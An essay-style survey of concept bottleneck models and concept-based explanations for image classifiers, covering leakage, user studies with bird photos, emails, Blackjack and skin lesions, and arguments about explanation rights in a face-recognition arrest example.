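The researchers tested interventions by replacing the model's concept predictions with the true values from the dataset, which ruled out user error. On knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On bird images, the model needed several corrections to improve much, and independently trained models benefited more than jointly trained ones. An X-ray model trained with a very small $\lambda$ became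 slightly worse when given the correct values, because its "bone spur" score had come to represent something else.

### Concepts from pretrained models

Several recent systems avoid hand annotation by taking concepts from models that connect images with text. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose visual features for each label, and an object detector that accepts text to mark which of them appear in the training photos. The detector looks only for the features listed for the photo's own label, and all others count as absent. If "white throat" is on the Savannah sparrow's list but not on that of another white-throated species, the system learns that the other species has no white throat, and the concept it learns is closer to "white throat on a Savannah sparrow".

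In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) derive concepts from the network itself. Their method, PCBM-ReD, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features to find directions the encoder already uses. For each direction, a multimodal model describes the training images that activate it most, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases. The language model then scores these phrases and keeps those that name something visible, help tell the labels apart and don't describe the background.

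A selection algorithm adds phrases one at a time, choosing the one that best helps to reconstruct the image features. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so PCBM-ReD can write the features $I$ of a photo as a weighted sum of the text features $c_j$ of the selected phrases:

$$I = \sum_{j} w_j c_j + \varepsilon$$

The method allows only a few weights $w_j$ to be nonzero and uses them as the concept scores. It discards the remainder $\varepsilon$ and computes the label from the weighted sum of concepts. In an invented example, a photo of a Savannah sparrow might be represented as 0.6 × "streaked brown breast" plus 0.3 × "short pale bill", and each label's score would be the sum of these two concepts' contributions and a constant.

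PCBM-ReD is nearly as accurate as an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features. Averaged over 11 datasets, it labels 86.97% of images correctly, compared with 87.38% for the linear classifier. On CUB it is slightly more accurate, with 84.80% against 84.54%.

The top concepts for "horned puffin" are sensible, and include black and white plumage and a yellow beak with a coloured tip. Some of the other phrases are less convincing. The top concept for a correctly labelled Tibetan terrier is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", but Tibetan terriers don't have stripes. The weight on this phrase helped to reconstruct the photo's features, whether or not the phrase makes sense to a reader. The ban on background phrases has a similar weakness, because it removes grass from the vocabulary but doesn't stop CLIP from encoding it.

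High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. Shi and colleagues explain that if a bottleneck has enough concepts, a linear classifier can recover the original predictions from it even if the concept values are random mixtures of the image features. The values then contain nearly all the information the network extracted from the photo, but the concept names don't describe them. PCBM-ReD limits the number of non-zero weights, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

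### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. This extra information is usually encoded in fractional scores. For example, the sparrow's chest may be hidden in two photos, so that neither "striped chest" nor "warm-coloured chest" is visible. The "striped chest" detector has learned something about grass, and gives 0.35 to the bird in short grass and 0.15 to the one in tall grass. The "warm-coloured chest" score is 0 in both photos.

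| | Short grass | Tall grass |
|---|---|---|
| Striped chest, as the user sees it | not detected | not detected |
| Striped chest, as the model uses it | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Savannah score | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Probability of "Savannah" | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Label | Savannah | Le Conte's |

The two explanations are identical, but the labels differ because of the grass. If the user intervenes to confirm that no stripes are visible, setting the value to exactly 0, the probability for the first photo drops from 0.55 to 0.38 and the label changes, even though the user agreed with the classifier about the stripes. If the bird was a Savannah sparrow, the user's correct input has produced a wrong label.

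*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. A bottleneck model should do no better than chance on this data, but it was highly accurate when the concept scores were decimals. When the scores were rounded to 0 or 1, its accuracy fell to near 0.5. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) used post hoc explanation methods to see which parts of the input the concept scores depended on, and found that the scores didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This second result depends on the explanation methods being reliable.

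Leakage has a definition in terms of mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A concept leaks information about the label $Y$ if its predicted score $\hat{C}_i$ tells more about the label than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, where, for example, the score for "striped chest" also reveals whether the throat is white.

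*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure of leakage: how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. If that predictor could reach 80% and the model reaches 88%, the extra eight points must come from information other than the true concepts. The measure can miss leakage, since a poor model may leak a lot and still score below 80%.

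The obvious remedy for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats models that do this as free of leakage by definition, provided they learn concepts separately from the label. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggests that leakage may persist whatever format the scores take. This seems right, because if a detector wrongly reports stripes whenever it sees short grass, a score of 1 still carries information about the grass. Rounding leaves less room for extra information, but it also removes legitimate uncertainty, for example about a chest that is half in shadow.

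### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because nobody can name and annotate everything that distinguishes 200 species. A model restricted to such a list can't use the rest of the photo, so it will be inaccurate and people won't use it. A practical model therefore needs some information from outside the list. The question is whether it can use that information and still have concepts that users can read and correct.

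Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if two conditions hold. Each concept's internal representation must divide into a part that stands for the concept, which an intervention changes, and a remainder $R_i$. First, the remainders together, $R$, must keep what the photo $X$ reveals about the label beyond the true concepts $C$:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Second, the information that a concept contributes to the label must be in the part that the intervention changes. In the sparrow example, the grass would have its own number, and setting "striped chest" to 0 would not change that number.

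To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong labels after the true concept values have replaced the predicted ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_y\left(f(g(x \mid C := c)), y\right)\right]$$

The model is then trained to use correct concepts together with whatever else it has encoded. The penalty directly promotes only the first condition. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that the second follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and it is simpler to read a concept where the intervention puts it than to store it again elsewhere.

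The main test used a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A model trained to avoid leakage labelled 47.61% of the photos correctly. A second model, with the same 22 concepts, 500 unnamed values and the new penalty, reached 73.31%. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the first and improved when it received correct concept values. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as when the first model was trained twice (4.45). Without the penalty, only 2.01 were the same.

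This refutes the claim that leakage always makes interventions fail, but it is a weaker defence of the explanations. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts while 500 smaller weights jointly decide the label. The leaky model was right about at least a quarter of the photos that the other model got wrong, probably mostly because of the unnamed values. A list of concepts would leave out the values that mattered for those photos.

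Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. The second point seems wrong for the last step of a model without leakage. Such a model makes more mistakes, but the listed concepts and their weights account for every label it gives, including the wrong ones. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leaked information can include shortcuts, and doesn't try to disprove this concern, arguing that all deep networks share it. But an auditor may have asked for a concept bottleneck model to rule out shortcuts.

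Whether leakage is acceptable therefore depends on the audience. A birdwatcher who wants the right species and a way to correct the classifier is better off with the 73% model. An auditor who has to show that the label doesn't depend on the grass can't do so from a list that omits 500 of the values the classifier uses.

An interface can show the total of the unnamed values if they enter the last step as a separate sum, as they do in this model. For the sparrow with neither concept detected, it might show a starting value of −0.5, 0 for striped chest, 0 for warm-coloured chest and +1.1 for other visual evidence. These add up to a score of 0.6, which gives "Savannah" a probability of 0.65. The user can see that the named concepts alone would have given "Le Conte's", and that the classifier is relying on visual evidence outside those concepts.

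## Whether people can understand and use the concepts

The usual argument for concept-based explanations is that people already think in terms of properties like streaks and throats, so an explanation that uses them must be human-friendly. This combines three claims: people recognise the concepts, can keep as many in mind as the explanation contains, and do a task better with them. A birdwatcher may recognise all 112 bird attributes in CUB but be unable to follow an explanation that uses every one, or may follow an explanation that uses six and still accept a wrong label.

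### Recognising a concept

It is hardest to ensure that people will recognize a classifier's concepts when nobody chose them in advance. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that finds its own concepts with a sparse autoencoder and computes the label from them. The contributions of all concepts add up exactly to the label's score, and the contributions of all pixels add up to each concept's activation. This makes the explanation faithful, but people may still be unable to tell what a concept represents.

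The researchers drew 100 concepts at random from an early layer of the network and 100 from a late one, and added 30 ordinary channels from each layer as a baseline. Thirty-eight volunteers each looked at 46 sets of ten images and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent each set was. Each concept had two versions, one with the relevant part of every image highlighted and one with the images alone, and no volunteer saw both.

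In both layers, the volunteers rated the concepts as far more interpretable than the channels. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points, probably because the shared curve is hard to notice in ten photos of different objects without highlighting.

The true effect of highlighting may be smaller than these figures. The published comparison covers concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting, and items picked for their low scores tend to score higher when other people rate them. Only about four people rated each version, so one harsh rater could lower a concept's average enough to include it in the comparison.

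The ratings also don't show whether people recognised the same thing. Volunteers never had to say what they saw, and they were told that a concept could be interpretable even if it was hard to put into words. Two people who both gave a 5 may have had different properties in mind, just as people who named ACE's groups of image pieces often chose different words.

A written explanation needs a name for each concept, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried software that matches concepts with common English words. In their example, the classifier labelled a basketball photo "volleyball". The researchers described four concepts that had counted towards both "basketball" and "volleyball" as balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts, and limbs. The best of the software's top three suggestions for each concept were "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible", respectively. Readers would understand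 "flexible" if they saw the highlighted images, but would be unlikely to think of limbs from the word alone.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from words instead. The method collects phrases that describe each class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to outline what they describe in photos. It keeps the phrases that the model finds often enough and that together cover the object well. The resulting heatmap shows where in the image each named concept counted toward the classification.

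However, the filter tends to remove phrases about the background, because they would fit the object's outline badly. As with PCBM-ReD, the explanation can therefore miss a classifier's use of grass. Elisha and colleagues suggest that such concepts may reduce the influence of misleading correlations, but their method doesn't change the classifier, so it can't reduce that influence on the classifier itself.

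Even when people choose the concepts by hand, the words used for them can fail to match what the detector learned. For the sparrow experiment, Bogani and colleagues reworded some of CUB's attributes to make them easier to interpret. They changed "brown crown" to "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers, and "buff nape" to "warm-coloured eyebrow". The original attributes describe the colour of the top of the head and the back of the neck. A participant could therefore recognise a crest while the detector was responding to something else.

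### Concepts that are harder to detect than the species

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that defining the concepts with different sets of example photos led to very different explanations. They also found that the concepts are often harder for networks to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network can identify a sparrow but not a striped chest, it probably didn't use the stripes to identify the sparrow.

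The sparrow classifier has this problem. Bogani and colleagues trained its concept detectors on 4,745 photos of other species. Only 6.8% of those photos had the attribute "striped breast". They then tested the detectors on 59 photos of the two sparrows.

| Attribute in CUB | What participants read | Share of photos with the attribute in which the detector found it | Share of detections that were correct |
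|---|---|---|---|
| striped breast | striped chest | 97% | 54% |
| buff breast | warm-coloured chest | 97% | 67% |
| white throat | white throat | 77% | 82% |
| solid belly | plain sides | 45% | 93% |
| buff nape | warm-coloured eyebrow | 59% | 41% |
| brown crown | crested head | 30% | 50% |

About half of the photos have each attribute, so random guessing would also make about half of a detector's detections correct. The last two detectors did no better. The figures for "striped breast" imply that its detector reported stripes in about 54 of the 59 photos, including most of the photos of Le Conte's sparrows.

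The classifier still labelled 81.4% of the photos correctly. It can do this because, as in the earlier example of leakage, it uses how strongly it detects each concept, while people see only "detected" or "not detected". The instructions warned participants that photos with the same combination of detected features could therefore get different labels.

Some of the errors in the table probably come from CUB's species-wide annotations. For the experiment, Bogani and colleagues selected 20 photos in which all the relevant parts were visible, and they checked the concepts by hand. None of the correctly labelled photos had more than two concept errors, so participants saw more accurate concept lists than the table suggests.

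### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that study participants preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. Many systems use more. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier has 112, and FaCT learns 8,192 or 16,384 per layer, although far fewer are active in any one photo. Even 32 may be too many, since people may be willing to look at that many concepts without being able to reason about them together.

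Shortening the list can leave much of the score unexplained. In one of FaCT's examples, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". If the six largest contributions were all this size, together they would account for only about a quarter of the score.

Bogani and colleagues kept to six concepts to limit the mental effort. Six were enough because their classifier had only two labels. They chose the six from attributes that CUB assigns to one of the two sparrows but not the other. The last step of the classifier labelled all 59 test photos correctly when given the annotated values of these attributes. Six yes-or-no attributes could not distinguish 200 species, because they have only 64 possible combinations. A birdwatcher who wants help with any bird would need a longer list, or one that changes with the species.

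### Looking at predictions instead

People can also learn about a classifier by looking at images and its predictions. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether explanations help people learn more than they would this way. They used artificial images, so they knew which attributes influenced the classifier, and asked 240 people to identify these attributes.

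People who simply compared images and predictions were better at finding out what a classifier relies on than people who received concept-based explanations. Counterfactual images worked about as well as the simple comparison overall, and better for some attributes. These results don't rule out that concepts help with a different task, deciding whether to accept a label. But the simple comparison is a harder baseline for concept-based explanations to beat than giving people no information.

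### Four kinds of help with two sparrows

The best evidence on whether concepts help people decide comes from Bogani and colleagues, who ran two experiments with a total of 705 participants after exclusions. In the bird experiment, 342 people from the UK each classified ten photos as a Savannah or a Le Conte's sparrow. Everyone first saw three example photos of each species. One group worked without help, a second saw the classifier's label, a third saw the label and the six concepts, and a fourth saw both and could switch the concepts on or off to see whether the label changed. The classifier labelled eight of each person's ten photos correctly. Participants received no feedback, but the five most accurate in each group earned a £5 bonus.

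| Help | All photos | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| label and fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the other two columns, and rounding makes them imprecise by several percentage points.

Both groups with concepts were significantly more accurate than the unaided group (p = 0.016 for fixed concepts and p = 0.005 for editable ones), while the group with only the label was not (p = 0.512). However, neither concept group differed significantly from the label group (p = 1 for fixed concepts and p = 0.637 for editable ones, after correction for multiple comparisons), so these results don't show that concepts help more than a label alone.

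The gain over no help came from photos that the classifier had labelled correctly. When it was wrong, people with any kind of help seem to have done worse than people without, though these differences weren't significant either. Similarly, people in HIVE accepted many wrong labels. Someone who accepted every label in this study would have scored 80%, only three points below the best group.

The groups with concepts also had an advantage that the table doesn't show, because their instructions included a guide that the other two groups didn't get. It listed the six features, explained which species each one indicated, and showed where on the bird to look. Participants who had learned that streaks indicate a Savannah sparrow could use this on every photo without looking at what the classifier had detected. Testing another group with the guide and the label, but no detected concepts, would show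 how much of the gain came from the guide.

If the guide was the useful part, concepts may work better as teaching material than as explanations of single decisions. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Das and others in which people played a game unaided, then with concept-based explanations, then unaided again. The explanations improved their play, but there were only 15 people per group. Teaching is also closer to what most of the interviewed Merlin users wanted, which was to learn to identify birds themselves.

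### Do concepts beat a bare label?

Thirty of the 86 people who could edit the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the remaining 56 were 86% accurate, significantly higher than the 79% for the group given only the label (p = 0.049). This is the paper's main evidence that concepts improve on a label alone.

Excluding people who didn't click on the concepts creates a self-selection problem. Those who did click were probably more motivated or attentive, and might have done better with only the label too. The label group will also have included less engaged people, but they had nothing to click on, so the same rule couldn't remove them.

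Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because excluding non-editors in their other experiment, on emails, didn't improve accuracy comparably. Their supplementary figures weaken this reply. In the email experiment, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with editable concepts were 1.65 times those without help, and 2.04 times after the exclusion. For birds, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. The exclusion therefore raised both ratios, and by only somewhat less for emails. Even after it, editable concepts for emails weren't significantly better than the label alone (p = 0.257).

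In a second comparison, of individual photos, participants were right about 88% of those for which they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others (p < 0.001). The difference remained among people who edited at least once, so differences between keen and careless participants don't fully explain it. But people chose which photos to edit, and may have chosen those in which they could see the features clearly.

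Correctly labelled photos contributed more to the higher accuracy after the exclusion than wrongly labelled ones did. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to people resisting the classifier's mistakes, since accuracy on wrongly labelled photos rose from 60% to 65%, but these were only two photos in ten and add about one percentage point overall. Accuracy on correctly labelled photos rose from 89% to 91%, which adds about 1.6 points. The editors' advantage over the label group was significant for correctly labelled photos (p = 0.031) but not for wrongly labelled ones.

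Comparing the groups as assigned is the safest test, and it doesn't settle whether editable concepts work better than a label. The observed four-point advantage might be real but too small to establish with about 85 people per group. An experiment could avoid the bias from people choosing whether to click by requiring everyone in the concept group to check the concepts before answering and giving the label group a similar compulsory task.

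The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers excluded 38% of the people recruited for the bird experiment, nearly all of them for failing attention checks and most of them from the unaided group. If the checks removed inattentive people, the remaining unaided participants were unusually careful, and the benefit of help may be larger than the results suggest. The researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to whichever groups still needed people, but an analysis of the first 400, whose assignment was fully random, gave the same results.

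### Emails with fuzzy concepts

The email experiment had the same four groups, and its 363 participants decided whether each of ten emails was legitimate or fraudulent. Bogani and colleagues expected the task to be familiar but concepts such as "operational tone", "update notification" and "problem alert" to be open to interpretation. Two of the researchers independently marked the concepts and agreed on 74% of the judgments for emails and 90% for birds.

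People without help were right 76% of the time. The label raised this to 81%, and the label with concepts raised it to 83%, whether or not people could edit the concepts. All three kinds of help were significantly better than none but didn't differ significantly from each other.

Concepts worked better here than for the birds when the classifier was wrong. In those cases, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with only the label (p = 0.047). Perhaps people who already know what a fraudulent email looks like can tell when the listed reasons don't fit. But the group that could edit the concepts showed no significant advantage in these cases, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

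Participants edited the email concepts less precisely than the bird concepts. They changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones, compared with 33% and 5% for the birds. They were no more accurate on emails where they had changed a concept (82%) than on the rest (83%). If people disagree about whether an email has an operational tone, some corrections will make the classifier's input worse.

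The groups did not differ significantly in overall trust in the classifier in either experiment. People who had edited concepts gave it a lower rating than the label groups did on only one statement, that it could do the task better than a novice. They had seen it miss features that they could see themselves.

### Blackjack players and dermatologists

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues also tested concept bottleneck models with people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). In their larger experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack. A model recognised the cards, reported concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and suggested a move. One version of the model was 98.9% accurate, while the other was 81.3% accurate because its training cards had differently styled aces and sevens.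 With each version, some players saw only the suggestion, some also saw the concepts, and some could change the concepts with sliders, with or without heatmaps.

The researchers counted a move as correct if it was the best one according to a Blackjack strategy guide. With the more accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose correctly 91.0% of the time, versus 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-tailed test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value.

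Being able to change the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy, and only 23 of the 52 players with sliders used them. Sliders may have been a poor choice because, as Bogani and colleagues point out, a value halfway between "the dealer has a ten" and "the dealer doesn't have a ten" makes no sense. They also criticise the study for its small groups of 13 people and for using a task that is unusual for a concept bottleneck model.

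The players' opinions would have been a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. On a questionnaire about explanation quality, with a maximum score of 1, players who had seen no explanation from the accurate model gave an average of 0.74, the same as some groups with concepts and sliders.

In the second experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photos and judged whether each showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model classified seven of them correctly. It used 22 clinical concepts chosen by dermatologists, such as "plaque" and "scale". All the participants could change the concepts, and half also saw heatmaps.

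The seven participants who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't. With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect of editing. It also can't show whether concepts helped the doctors, because nobody worked without the model, with only the label, or with concepts they couldn't change.

The doctors agreed with the model's original label on 65.6% of the photos whose concepts they edited and 81.8% of the rest. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing brought trust closer to the model's real accuracy of 70%. But the doctors may have edited the concepts because they already doubted the label.

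When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections with the true values, the labels improved. In Furby and colleagues' study, people's edits often made the concepts more accurate, but the labels didn't improve except with the less accurate Blackjack model. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the label. They conclude that the model gave weight to different concepts than the people did. A doctor can therefore recognise every concept and correct one properly without changing the model's diagnosis.

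### When concepts helped

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to identify, and when people interact with them. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

It is plausible that people need to be unsure before they use the list, since somebody who is certain has little reason to consult it. Participants gave the highest confidence rating in 25% of their answers about emails and 12% of those about birds. But the two experiments also differed in how clear the concepts were and in whether people judged text or photos, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of uncertainty. Giving the same sparrow photos to beginners and experienced birders would be a better test.

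The evidence that people need clear concepts is more direct, because people corrected the classifier's concept errors much more selectively when they could check the concepts on a bird. The need for interaction is the least certain, since the evidence for it comes mainly from people who chose to interact. Players in the Blackjack experiment also benefited from concepts they couldn't change.

The dermatology results suggest that, for concepts to be usable, correcting one must also move the label in the direction a person expects. The sparrow classifier makes this easy, because its last step is a weighted sum and each concept is supposed to indicate one species. In a model with many concepts and a more complicated last step, users may have to experiment to find out which corrections matter, and many won't bother.

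## Explanation in the human-centred view of AI ethics

Everyone in the experiments so far could see the classifier's output and decide what to do with it. Other people never see the output, because someone else runs the classifier on their photo and makes a decision about them. An explanation may not help these people do any task better, but they may have a right to one anyway. The usual grounds for such a right come from human-centred AI ethics, the view that people should design and judge AI systems by how well they serve human interests, agency and rights.

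### Four claims under one name

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), presented that April by its advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Transparency includes explanation, which must suit the stakeholder concerned. Accountability includes redress, a way to get mistakes put right.

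The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and UNESCO adopted similar principles. The OECD's principles (2019) call for plain information about the factors behind an output, where feasible and useful, and for information that lets people challenge an output that harms them. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) states that people should know when AI informs a decision about them, and should be able to request an explanation if the decision affects their safety or rights.

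Researchers in human-computer interaction have put more emphasis on design. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a system can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, yet the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. He prefers interfaces that show people the effects of their choices in advance to explanations of surprising results afterwards. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl want designers of explanations to start with the people who will receive them and the social setting those people work in. They recommend involving those people in the design and asking whose values the design leaves out.

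Between them, these sources claim that AI should serve people's interests, that people should stay in control of it, that it should respect their rights, and that they should have a say in its design. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A very accurate classifier that nobody can overrule may serve people's interests while taking away their control. A panel of users could help design an app that infringes the rights of people outside the panel. Calling an explanation "human-centred" therefore leaves unclear which requirement it is meant to meet.

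### A wrong match

Suppose the police have a blurry camera image of a thief in a pharmacy and compare it with 500,000 photos in a database. Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar each photo's list is to the thief's, so it works much like an image classifier with one label per person in the database. It returns everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. One of them is Marta, who was at work during the theft. An officer thinks she looks like the thief in the image, and the police arrest her.

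Suppose also that the software wrongly matches two different people in only one comparison out of 100,000. The expected number of wrong matches in this search is

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 5$$

If the thief is also in the database and the software finds them, there are about six candidates, so without other evidence the probability that Marta is the thief is about one in six. If the thief isn't in the database, the probability is zero. But an officer who hears only that the software makes one error in 100,000 comparisons could easily conclude that she is almost certainly guilty.

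The four claims apply to different people here. The officer controls the software, but that control doesn't help Marta if the officer accepts the match. She has an interest in not being arrested for somebody else's theft, and a right to a fair procedure even if the software is usually correct. She probably had no say in the software's design.

### Why the police might owe Marta an explanation

One argument appeals to autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life:

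1. People should be able to direct their own lives.
2. To do this, they need to understand decisions that greatly affect them.
3. Marta's arrest greatly affects her, and the match was one of the reasons for it.
4. So the police owe her an explanation that covers the match.

The second premise is too strong. People direct their lives well while relying on medicines and aircraft they don't understand. More plausibly, they need to know enough to choose what to do next. For Marta, this includes knowing that the police used face recognition, what they intend to do now, and whether her photo will stay in the database. A heatmap of her face wouldn't show any of this, and she can't change her face in response to it. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) similarly argues that people subject to a decision need to know what a system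 is for and how an organisation uses it, as well as how it works.

A second argument concerns the ability to contest a decision:

1. Someone harmed by a mistaken decision should be able to challenge it.
2. An effective challenge has to identify what is wrong with the decision.
3. Marta can't identify this without an explanation.
4. So the police owe her one.

The third premise is the doubtful one here. Marta can use her employer's records to prove that she was elsewhere, even if she knows nothing about the software. But many people have no alibi for an afternoon three months ago, and an alibi wouldn't stop the software from matching her to the next blurry image of the same thief. To dispute the match itself, she or her lawyer would need the camera image, the database photo, the score and threshold, the number of other candidates, and the rate of wrong matches for images of this quality.

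This argument makes faithfulness essential. Suppose a heatmap highlights Marta's nose, but the score was high mainly because both photos had the same harsh lighting from above. Her lawyer might then spend the hearing arguing about the wrong feature. A contrastive explanation that showed why the software scored Marta above the next candidate would help more, although the two scores might differ by a meaningless 0.01.

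How much Marta has to understand depends on why it matters that she can contest the decision. If the only purpose is to correct mistakes, an independent examiner could check the match for her. If letting people contest decisions is also a way of respecting them, she needs an explanation she can follow and respond to, even if the examiner would have found the mistake.

According to the argument from accountability, people who exercise power over others, such as the police, should answer for how they use it by giving reasons that others can examine. "The software matched her" is an adequate reason only if the police can also show that they were right to rely on the software. They therefore owe an account to courts and auditors as well as to Marta.

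That account has to cover many searches. The European Commission's *Recital 32*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, warns that inaccurate remote biometric identification can lead to biased results and discrimination. If the software wrongly matched women five times as often as men, an explanation of Marta's match would not show it. An auditor would need error rates for each group and records of how often officers rejected a match.

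### If the opaque system makes fewer mistakes

The philosopher Alex John London objects to putting explanation first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. Evidence that it worked justified prescribing it, and London thinks careful testing of a diagnostic system's accuracy can justify its use in the same way. Patients could be worse off if doctors rejected an accurate system because nobody could explain it.

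The objection has some force when applied to face recognition. Suppose a system with readable reasons leads to 20 wrongful arrests a year and an opaque one leads to five. Choosing the readable system would mean 15 more wrongful arrests a year, and most people would surely rather not be arrested than get a good explanation of their arrest. Proponents of the human-centred view can't easily dismiss this, since they claim that their view serves people's interests.

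However, the five people the opaque system gets wrong still need a way to challenge the result. The police can tell them the score, the threshold, the number of candidates and the error rate without knowing what each number inside the network means. London's argument therefore works against a requirement to use only models that people can understand, but much less well against a duty to give people what they need to contest a decision. Marta's situation also differs from a patient's because she never agreed to the search, while a patient can usually refuse a treatment or ask another doctor.

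The argument also requires evidence of accuracy in actual use. Accuracy on sharp passport photos is weak evidence of accuracy on blurry camera images, just as a husky classifier's score on ordinary photos was weak evidence of how it would classify huskies on snow. An explanation can help developers find such a weakness before anyone deploys the system, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want one.

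### Interpretable models instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person who receives it can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, and says that for many problems developers can find one that is as accurate as an opaque model.

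Rudin illustrates the weakness of heatmaps with a photo of a husky. The heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much like the one for "transverse flute", so a heatmap would seem to support an absurd label equally well. A court given a heatmap of Marta's face as the reason for the match would have the same problem, because the heatmaps for the other five candidates could look just as convincing.

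One reply is that interpretable design doesn't guarantee an interpretable result. Participants in the HIVE study could barely use ProtoTree's decisions to spot mistakes, and concept scores can carry information that their names don't describe. Concepts are also hard to use for face recognition, because a list such as "narrow nose, high forehead" fits thousands of people in a large database, and a blurry image may not show either feature reliably. Rudin's claim about accuracy is more convincing for tables of data, where each column already means something, than for photos of faces.

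A better reply is that Marta doesn't need an approximation of the model. The score, threshold and candidate list are records of what the software did, so Rudin's argument about post hoc explanations doesn't apply to them. But they don't show why the score was high. If a fair decision depends on knowing why, and no available model can show it, the police shouldn't base an arrest on the score. They could still use the match as a lead and look for independent evidence.

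### Explanations that discourage appeals

The arguments for a duty to explain assume that an explanation helps people stand up for themselves. But an explanation could also pacify people, so that they accept a decision they ought to challenge. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, gave an early warning of this in its critique of the EU guidelines, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. The group notes that few people are likely to be curious about a system they already trust.

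A 2026 study by researchers in Dublin provides some evidence, though it concerned court decisions rather than images. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

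| | No explanation | How the AI works | How it reached this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people's feeling that the court respected them.

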